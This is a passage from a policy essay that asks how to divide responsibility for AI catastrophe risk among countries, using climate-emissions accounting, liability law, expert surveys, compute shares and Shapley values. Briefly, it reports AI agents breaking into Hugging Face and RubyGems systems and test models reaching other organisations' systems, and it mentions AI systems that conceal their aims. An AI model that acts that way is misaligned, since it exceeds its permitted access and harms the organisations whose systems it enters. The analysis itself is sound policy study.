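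Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a laboratory runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year for ten years and then closes. The chance of getting through any one year safely is 0.99, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Now suppose a company releases a model that adds a risk of only 0.2% a year, but people keep using it for fifty years. The chance of a catastrophe at some point is

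1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The totals are almost equal, but after ten years without a catastrophe, the laboratory has closed and left nothing dangerous behind, while the released model still carries a risk of about 7.7% over the remaining forty years. That risk remains even if the company that made the model went bankrupt in the second year.

Lasting dangers also add up. If companies released one such model every year for ten years, and each added 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, that risk would reach about 2% and stay there even if nobody released another model. So AI risk partly accumulates, as carbon dioxide does, and some of this year's risk comes from decisions that companies made several years ago.

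The risk from a released model may fade faster than the warming from carbon dioxide, though. Old models fall behind, and defenders learn to block the attacks they make possible. If the yearly risk from the model halved every five years, the total over fifty years would be about 1.5% instead of 9.5%. The model would then be more like methane, which does most of its damage early. The risk could also grow for a while if people combined an old model with new tools. Nobody has good estimates of these rates, so it is unclear how much of today's AI risk will last.

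Sebok's objection to Oberdiek fails for lasting dangers, because people don't regain their options while the danger remains. Lasting dangers also change what a state could owe. Once a danger has passed without doing damage, there is nothing left to put right, though someone may still be to blame. But a farmer who finds an old artillery shell in his field may have a duty to get it removed, although he didn't put it there, and the army that fired it has a stronger duty. A dangerous model in circulation is likewise a bad situation now, so remedial responsibility for it can arise before any catastrophe.

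### Why damages afterwards would come too late

Courts usually impose liability only after harm has occurred. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) notes that judges and scholars often treat injury as a general requirement of tort law, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongs. One exception is that a slowly but steadily growing number of jurisdictions compensate patients who lose a chance of recovery through a doctor's mistake, according to Jotwell. Courts also disagree about buyers who sue over a product defect that hasn't yet shown itself. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that these buyers should lose because a risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests, and neither utilitarian reasoning nor justice supports making people pay for it.

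For most accidents, it makes sense to wait until someone is harmed before holding anyone liable. Most faulty brakes never cause a crash, and a court that waits can award money to the few people who were hurt instead of everyone who might have been. Waiting works less well when the money would come too late to help the victim much. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a cancer case of this kind and defend the philosopher David McCarthy's theory, under which people are liable for imposing a risk and not only for the harm that follows.

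Waiting until after an AI catastrophe to assign blame could fail completely, because the victims might be dead, the company gone, and no court left to hear the case. Even in a milder catastrophe, a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay only 1% of its own value, or $10 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes the company take into account only a hundredth of the expected damage to others.

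In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge companies for catastrophic risk earlier, when an AI system has caused a smaller harm and there is still a victim who can sue and a company that can pay. The company would compensate the victim for the actual loss and also pay punitive damages, an extra sum that reflects the risk of a far worse harm.

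For example, suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank's network and does $50 million of damage. The court finds that one in 10,000 failures of this kind would get out of hand and cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is

$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion,

so the company would pay $1.05 billion in total. Scheuerman's complaint about suits without an injury doesn't apply, since the bank suffered a real loss.

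Real incidents could now lead to such cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days by the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents also took part in a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models reached other organisations' systems during tests. If one of the affected organisations sued, a court following Weil would ask what the same failure could have done with a more capable model or a more sensitive target.

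The proposal works only if smaller failures come before the catastrophe and resemble it. A group that designs a virus with a model's help might succeed on its first attempt, and an AI system that concealed its aims might cause no small accidents to sue over. Courts would also need a probability like the 1 in 10,000 in the example, which experts can't reliably supply. In the United States, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the actual harm, and in this example they are 20 times the harm.

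Applying Weil's idea to states raises a further problem. The extra $1 billion would go to the bank, although people in Bangladesh also faced the larger risk. Paying them would require something like a levy or an international fund.

### What developers and governments knew

The climate argument also requires that the state knew about the danger, or should have known. A mill owner in 1850 could not have known that his coal would warm the planet, which philosophers call *excusable ignorance*. Simon Caney thinks ignorance was no longer excusable by about 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. That date favors emitters, since scientists had warned the American government in the 1960s. Derek Bell, in *Global Climate Justice, Historic Emissions, and Excusable Ignorance* (2011), argues that even a good excuse doesn't automatically remove the duty to pay, as with the driver whose brakes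 failed.

Few AI developers could claim they didn't know about the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In March 2023, industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but no pause followed. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Companies have trained all of today's most capable models since then.

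Governments heard the warnings too. Druzin and colleagues note that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the statement's words to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. In November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China. Trump has since dismissed the risk, but electing a leader who doesn't believe the warnings doesn't erase a state's knowledge of them.

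Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks" but have no convincing technical solutions. According to Stanciuc, he acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour that summer. An executive who claimed never to have believed the warnings would still have a poor defence, because he would be admitting that he told the public his product might kill everyone without caring whether it was true.

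The companies deserve some credit for warning of the risk, and oil companies that played down their own research on warming behaved worse. But a warning reduces blame mainly when it gives people a chance to protect themselves, as a sign on an electric fence does. If the woman with the revolver had left a note on the kitchen table before she went upstairs, her housemate would have been in the same danger.

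### The dispute over the probability

Developers and governments knew there was a danger, but nobody knows how large it is, so they can still plead a narrower kind of ignorance. Almost any technology has some conceivable chance of causing a disaster, and it would be silly to blame a state for permitting a one-in-a-trillion risk. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe. They write that most experts who warn of extinction call the risk unclear and don't claim that it is likely.

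Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate how likely 24 AI risks were to cause different levels of harm. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts gave estimates only for risks in their own fields, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by September 2030.

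The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective safety measures. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
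| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts give 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changes. With the safety measures, they still give all 24 at least a 5% chance. These figures can't be added together because the risks overlap. For instance, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

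These figures are probably too high if AI catastrophe means harm on a global scale. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage, so some of the outcomes the experts had in mind may have been bad but not global. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

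The lowest of those estimates, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths, still amounts to an expected 80,000 deaths. If engineers estimated the same risk for a dam, it is hard to imagine a government leaving the safety measures to the owner. The disagreement between the Delphi panel and the forecasters affects how much a state should spend on safety and how severely to judge it, but a state that did nothing would be at fault on either set of figures.

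Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction. They rely on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious and irreversible harm. The moral point behind the principle is that not knowing the size of a risk doesn't excuse imposing it. The woman with the revolver, for example, couldn't defend herself by saying that she didn't know how many chambers were loaded. The legal duty is less certain than this moral point, because lawyers dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle.

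The difference between the two columns of the table may matter more for blame than the figures in either. It would be unfair to blame a state for a danger that nobody could reduce at a reasonable cost. But the panel thought that cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half, and from competition by more than half. These estimates are rough, because Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures and the experts may have imagined different policies. The largest risks also had the most room to fall. Still, if the panel is even roughly right, a government that neglects these measures exposes people to a large risk that it could have removed fairly cheaply.

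The experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI typically received a 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI, who were among the most vulnerable, mostly received a 2 or 3. But each rating combined an actor's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. A high score might therefore mean that the experts blamed developers, or only that they thought developers were in the best position to help. The experts also rated governments and regulators as a single group, so we can't use the ratings to compare the responsibility of the United States with that of China or Belize.

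## Measuring a country's share of the risk

A country's share of carbon dioxide emissions is also its share of the warming they cause. To calculate similar shares for AI risk, we would need a unit like the tonne that we could count and assign to a country. Each unit would also have to add roughly the same amount of danger.

Researchers already count several things that might be used to measure a country's share of the risk, including computing power, models and money. But they collect these figures to follow the industry, not to measure danger.

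### Computing power

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised chips, and models trained with more calculations have usually been more capable. This computing power, or compute, resembles carbon in that it is a physical quantity and outsiders can partly observe the chips, buildings and electricity needed to produce it.

The closest equivalent to a country's cumulative emissions would be the total compute, or number of calculations, its developers have used for training. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, according to an August 2026 chart by the analyst Dror Poleg. The split between them is much less clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish details such as training time for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*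 (2026), an annual survey of the field. The survey reports that American models take more compute to train than Chinese ones, but that the evidence for recent models is incomplete. When a developer gives no figures, researchers sometimes infer a model's compute from its test scores, which gives only a rough estimate.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts each country's large models instead of adding up their compute. It includes any model that took more than 10²³ calculations to train. Training such a model can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, and a model that cost a thousand times as much still counts only once.

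Chips are harder to hide than training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computer systems identified from company announcements and other public sources. The United States hosted about 75% of their computing power and China 15%. These systems made up only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is representative. The newer *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records and domestic chip production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates use different methods, so the drop from 15% to 10% doesn't show that China's share fell.

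Counting data centres gives a much stranger result, because a small server hall in Frankfurt counts the same as a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, which would put China fourth.

A chip's location doesn't show who uses it, since companies can rent computing power from abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia have been renting capacity to Chinese developers, and the American government has recently tightened its rules to stop this. Training a model this way adds to the compute total of the country where the data centre is, even if everyone who worked on the model was in Beijing.

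One could count chips by owner instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, and including it would raise China's share of the world's compute to around 8%.

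A country's estimated share also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database but measures compute by the electricity the chips need, and puts China's share at around 11%. The difference probably arises because China relies more on chips that need more power for the same work.

These figures all cover AI chips of every kind and purpose, so a chip used to recommend videos or sort photographs counts as much as one used to train a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories.

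### Models

A country's share of AI models seems to measure its share of the risk better than its share of chips does, because people would misuse or lose control of the models. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Notable models include those that advanced the state of the art, but also those with historical significance or many citations, so a model can be counted for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

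If the risk comes mainly from the most capable models, the American share is much larger. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Counting only the most capable model at any given time would therefore assign the United States 100% of the risk and China none. This seems to understate China's share, because once a Chinese model matches an American one that could help someone make a virus, both models could provide that help.

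We could avoid this by giving each country credit for how close it comes to the lead, but the size of the gap depends on the test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best American one 83.4, a gap of about 3%. But on another index, in late November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, compares the 3% figure with an April estimate by NIST, the American standards institute, that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. These findings are compatible, because leading models get similar scores on a test that most of them nearly pass and scores further apart on a harder one.

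Rankings of individual models also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September. A treaty that based duties on such a ranking would be out of date before governments ratified it.

Test scores are also a flawed unit because they can't be added together as tonnes of emissions can. Two models that each score 40 are not as capable as one that scores 80.

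### Money, chips and people

Investment is easy to add up. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 83% of the world total and 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. Britain came third with $5.9 billion. The American share was about 96% for generative AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that produce text or images.

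The gap between American and Chinese AI investment is smaller over a longer period. Since 2013, American companies have received $757.3 billion and Chinese companies $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than six to one. A later start date therefore lowers China's share of AI investment, whereas it raises China's share of historical carbon emissions.

Private investment figures also leave out government money. Chinese state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which is more than all the private investment in Chinese AI since 2013. Stanford HAI reports that the American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. In public and private money combined, the United States has spent only about two and a half times as much as China. This comparison is crude because the figures cover different years, but it shows how much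 the 23-to-1 ratio depends on which money is counted.

Investment measures danger even less directly than compute does. A billion dollars could pay for a more powerful model, a tool that reads X-rays or a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The money can also come from foreign investors. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi are partners in the Stargate project, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. If paying for a dangerous activity makes someone responsible for it, some of the responsibility belongs to investors in Japan and Abu Dhabi.

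A count based on who makes the chips would put Taiwan first by a wide margin. Taiwan's TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three main makers of the memory those chips need. China's alternative is still small; Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Assigning AI risk to the countries that make the chips would be like assigning emissions to the countries that extracted the fuel. In both cases the supplier earns money from the activity and could, in principle, refuse to sell.

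Figures for talent are the least useful. Stanford HAI identifies about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany, but its data don't cover China. The data also record where people work now, so an engineer who trained in Chennai and moved to California counts toward the American total. Of the countries covered, India lost the most AI researchers to other countries in 2025.

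### How the ranking changes

The table gives the United States' and China's shares of the world total for each measure where such a share can be calculated. The shares of models and investment are calculated from Stanford HAI's totals.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% | just over 5% |
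| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% |
| Best model on Epoch AI's index, since 2023 | 100% | 0% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 83% | 4% |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 96% | 1% |

The United States has the largest share of AI catastrophe risk on every measure, but that share ranges from about half to all of it. Its share of historical carbon dioxide emissions varies less, falling from about 25% to 20% when land use is included.

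Third place depends even more on the measure. South Korea is third for notable models, Britain for private investment and Germany for identified researchers. These rankings can also depend on how the compilers count a company that works in several countries.

Google's Gemini models, for example, are hard to assign to a single country. Google DeepMind develops them with researchers in several countries. It has its headquarters in London but has belonged to Google, a Californian company, since 2014. Google trains the models on chips of its own design, and TSMC makes nearly all chips of that class in Taiwan.

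Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, as American. Our World in Data assigns a model to the country where the main organisation behind it is located, so Gemini's country depends on whether that organisation is Google or DeepMind. Poleg divides a model's compute equally among all the countries associated with it. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so it can count the same model twice.

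Stanford HAI credits Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models in 2025 but Britain with only one, so it seems to treat most of DeepMind's work as American. If all of Google's models also counted as British, Britain would have at least 12 and would replace South Korea in third place. Dividing them equally between the two countries would cut the American total from 50 to about 44. Brazil makes a similar jump in the emissions tables when researchers include cleared forests, but those forests are clearly in Brazil, whereas Google's models could be assigned to either country.

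### Why compute doesn't measure danger

Better data could solve many of these problems. Governments could require companies to report how much compute they use, where the chips are and who has rented them. Even then, a country's share of compute would not equal its share of the risk, because the same amount of compute can produce a safer or a more dangerous system.

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming however careful its emitter is, but the danger from training an AI model depends on more than the amount of compute used. Suppose two laboratories each use 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. One removes virology papers from the training data, tests the model for several months and keeps it on guarded servers. The other trains its model to break into computer networks and releases it the same week. The second laboratory has created more danger with the same amount of compute.

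Safety work also uses compute, so a compute-based measure would count it as a contribution to the risk. Counting the millions of simulated attacks a company might run on its model to find weaknesses would be like counting the trees a country plants as carbon emissions.

The capability developers get from a given amount of compute also changes over time. Olmo 3.1 Think, a small model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up a model) than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that it gets comparable results on several tests because its developers chose and cleaned their data carefully. As methods improve, the same amount of compute may add more danger in 2026 than it did in 2020, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide causes nearly the same warming whenever it is emitted.

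Danger may also rise in steps rather than in proportion to compute. A thousand small models that can't provide useful information about viruses could together use as much compute as one large model that can guide someone through making a virus. If the small models pose no real threat, adding up their compute overstates the risk from the countries that built them.

Climate scientists solved a similar problem for other greenhouse gases, such as nitrous oxide, by using conversion factors based on the physics of each gas. Nobody knows how to calculate a factor that would weight an AI model's compute by how dangerous the model is. If we could measure that danger well enough to set the factor, we would no longer need to count the model's compute.

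### Dividing a joint risk

Even if we could measure danger directly, it would be hard to divide between countries, because one country's actions change how dangerous another country's work is.

An invented case with two countries, A and B, shows the difficulty. If neither develops frontier AI, the risk of catastrophe is zero. If only A does, it is 5%. If only B does, it is 12%, because B is less careful. If both do, it is 20%, because each worries about falling behind and cuts back on testing.

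Measuring each country's share by the risk it would create alone doesn't account for the full 20%. A would create 5% alone and B would create 12%, which add up to 17%, so 3 percentage points are assigned to neither country.

Another method is the *but-for contribution*, which is how much lower the risk would be if one country had not acted and everything else had followed its course. Without A, the risk would be 12%, so A's but-for contribution is

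20 − 12 = 8 points.

Without B, the risk would be 5%, so B's is

20 − 5 = 15 points.

These but-for contributions add up to 23 points, although the whole risk is only 20. The extra 3 points come from counting the race twice. If either A or B withdraws, the race ends and no longer adds its 3 points, so each country's but-for contribution includes all 3.

Each figure is correct by itself. If A's government wants to know how much safer the world would be if A stopped, the right answer is 8 points. But the figures don't work for dividing a bill. Suppose A and B have to pay for a $20 billion safety programme, at $1 billion for each point of risk. Charging them for their but-for contributions would raise $23 billion, which is $3 billion too much, while charging them for the risk each would cause alone would raise only $17 billion.

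In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method that can divide the risk among countries so that their shares always add up to the total. A country's *Shapley share* is the amount of risk it adds when it starts developing AI, averaged over every possible order in which the countries could start.

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B first, then A | 8 | 12 | 20 |
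| Average | 6.5 | 13.5 | 20 |

A would pay $6.5 billion and B $13.5 billion, which covers the programme exactly.

The Shapley shares give each country the risk it would cause alone plus half of the extra 3 points, so A gets 5 + 1.5 and B gets 12 + 1.5. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the risk makes it correct. The 3 points come from the race, which requires both countries. Similarly, two drivers who race each other through a town are more dangerous than the same two driving separately, and we can't sensibly attribute the extra danger to one driver or the other.

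We could divide the 3 points according to who was more to blame for them. Suppose A offered to slow down if B did the same, and B refused. It would then seem fair to assign all 3 points to B, which gives A 5 and B 15. If A had instead started the race by announcing that it would dominate the world, we might assign them all to A. Shapley's formula gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the four risk levels.

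This matters more when more of the danger comes from racing. If the risk with both countries racing were 40% instead of 20%, the extra risk would be 23 points, more than the countries' separate risks combined. The Shapley shares would be 16.5 points for A and 23.5 for B, and A's part of the total would rise from about a third to 41%, even though A is as careful as before. The experts in the Delphi survey rated competition between developers or states as a serious risk in its own right, so a large part of the real risk may be shared in this way.

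The method also requires estimates that nobody has. For two countries, we need to estimate the risk if neither develops frontier AI, if each does so alone, and if both do. For five countries there are 32 combinations, including odd ones such as only France, Japan and China developing it. The example also assumes that neither country copies the other's models and that neither makes the world safer by taking part. In practice, people would dispute both assumptions.

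Climate scientists faced a milder form of this problem. The warming from a country's emissions depends slightly on what others have emitted, partly because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps a little less heat when there is already more in the air. Other effects roughly cancel this out, so warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions. But more detailed models of the kind Brazil's proposal called for include these effects, so there is more than one way to divide the warming among countries.

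*Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change* (Trudinger and Enting, 2005) compared seven methods. Their results typically differed by no more than a few percent, with the largest differences for regions whose emissions had followed an unusual path over time. The choice of method mattered only about a fifth as much as other choices, such as which climate model to use or which gases to include. Climate scientists could tolerate these differences because the interactions between countries' emissions were small and they could run the same model with different countries' emissions. For AI, interactions between countries' contributions could account for most of the risk, and there is no equivalent model.

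### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Arguably, nobody needs exact shares. If three people push a car into a river, we can hold all of them responsible, and perhaps the one who suggested it more than the others, without working out how hard each one pushed. Governments could similarly agree that the United States has contributed most to AI risk and China second most, with both far ahead of every other country.

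The climate evidence gives this reply some support. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* compared five ways of measuring contributions and found that they gave similar results for large groups of countries, with industrialised countries accounting for around 60% of climate change and developing countries for around 40%. But the agreement might not hold for individual countries. The same pattern seems to hold for AI. The United States and China together account for more than three-quarters of the total on every measure in the table, so the division between these two and all other countries probably doesn't depend on which measure is used. A rough ranking is therefore enough to decide which governments should be the first to share safety information or accept inspections.

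Even if only the two leading countries shared the costs, their shares would depend on the measure they chose. Suppose they paid for a $100 billion fund in proportion to their contributions. The United States would pay about $63 billion if they counted notable models, $88 billion if they counted compute by location and $96 billion if they counted private investment in 2025. An American government would be unlikely to accept the last figure when an equally defensible measure would save it $33 billion.

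A ranking also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose that A and B in the invented case both rely on a third country, C, for their chips. C builds no models, but without its chips neither A nor B could build anything dangerous. If every other number stays the same, averaging over the six possible orders of the three countries gives Shapley shares of 3.5 points for A, 7 for B and 9.5 for C, so the chipmaker ranks first. C's but-for contribution is even larger, at 20 points, because without C the whole risk disappears.

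C is roughly in Taiwan's position, and few people would call Taiwan the country most responsible for AI risk. People might object that it sells a general tool and others decide what to do with it, or that other suppliers would eventually replace it. These objections are sensible, but they are judgements about what makes someone responsible. Someone has to make these judgements before calculating each country's share, and the ranking of A, B and C depends on them.

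Even among developers, the ranking measures the amount of activity, which is only an indirect guide to danger. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute on its territory as China, so China would be the larger source of risk only if each unit of its compute were more than seven times as dangerous. A laboratory that skipped its safety tests might create a difference that large. On the count of notable models, where the United States leads by 50 to 30, the average Chinese model would need to be only about 1.7 times as dangerous. An American official could plausibly claim that it is, and a Chinese official could plausibly claim that American models are more dangerous, because they have been the most capable in the world since 2023.

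## Open release, copying and theft

In the invented case, A and B each built frontier AI without help from the other. Real developers learn from one another, with and without permission. This is a problem for the third premise of the climate argument, that a country's contribution remains its own whatever other countries did. The premise holds for carbon dioxide emissions. But a Chinese company can use an American model to improve its own and then publish the improved version, which a criminal in a third country can run. If the criminal causes a disaster with it, it isn't obvious how much of the disaster to attribute to the United States.

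### Five ways capability spreads

AI capability spreads through published research, open weights, distillation, theft and independent rediscovery. These routes differ in what the recipient gets and in the original developer's role.

Publishing research lets other developers use its ideas. In 2017, the Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, a new design for neural networks. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design, and most leading language models since then have used some version of it. Other developers still had to find their own data, chips and engineers.

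Someone who downloads open weights gets a finished model. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably better at cyberattacks than any earlier open model.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, passes on selected skills. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in a 2024 paper that they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) covers the project in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

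Theft can involve model weights or trade secrets. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The secrets were designs and software for Google's AI supercomputers and did not include a model.

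Finally, people can reach the same idea separately. In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers, including Paul Werbos and David Parker, independently arrived at versions of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Independent discovery is harder to establish today, because researchers at AI companies read one another's papers and the companies hire one another's staff.

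### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies say Chinese companies have distilled their models on a huge scale without permission. Microsoft's security researchers suspected people linked to DeepSeek as early as 2024, according to Just Security. In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026)).

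Later that month Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and had named Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

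These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them because Anthropic holds the records. The best-known and most disputed accusation came in July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in its architecture. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports that others doubted Moonshot could have done it in the 15 days between 1 July, when Fable became available, and K3's preview. However, Fable had first launched in June, which weakens that objection.

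When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, Khaleej Times reports. This distinction is reasonable, because Anthropic itself says that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Its objection is to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. But whether a company broke a contract does not determine whether what it made is dangerous.

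The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that distillation helped at least some companies a good deal. Unnamed sources told Reuters that better safeguards against it had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, as The Business Times reports. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model for particular tasks. The model's basic abilities come from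 an earlier stage that needs a great deal of computing power.

### How long a lead lasts

Open models show how quickly capabilities become available to everyone, by whatever route. The table gives recent estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and two publications by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Frontier AI Trends Report* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

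| Published | Source | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | about 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI, using outside data | General | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in the table use different tests, so they don't show that the lag is growing. In its own tests, AISI found that the lag was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since shrunk. All the estimated lags are short compared with the decades over which carbon dioxide accumulated. Ordinary users don't have to wait much longer, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

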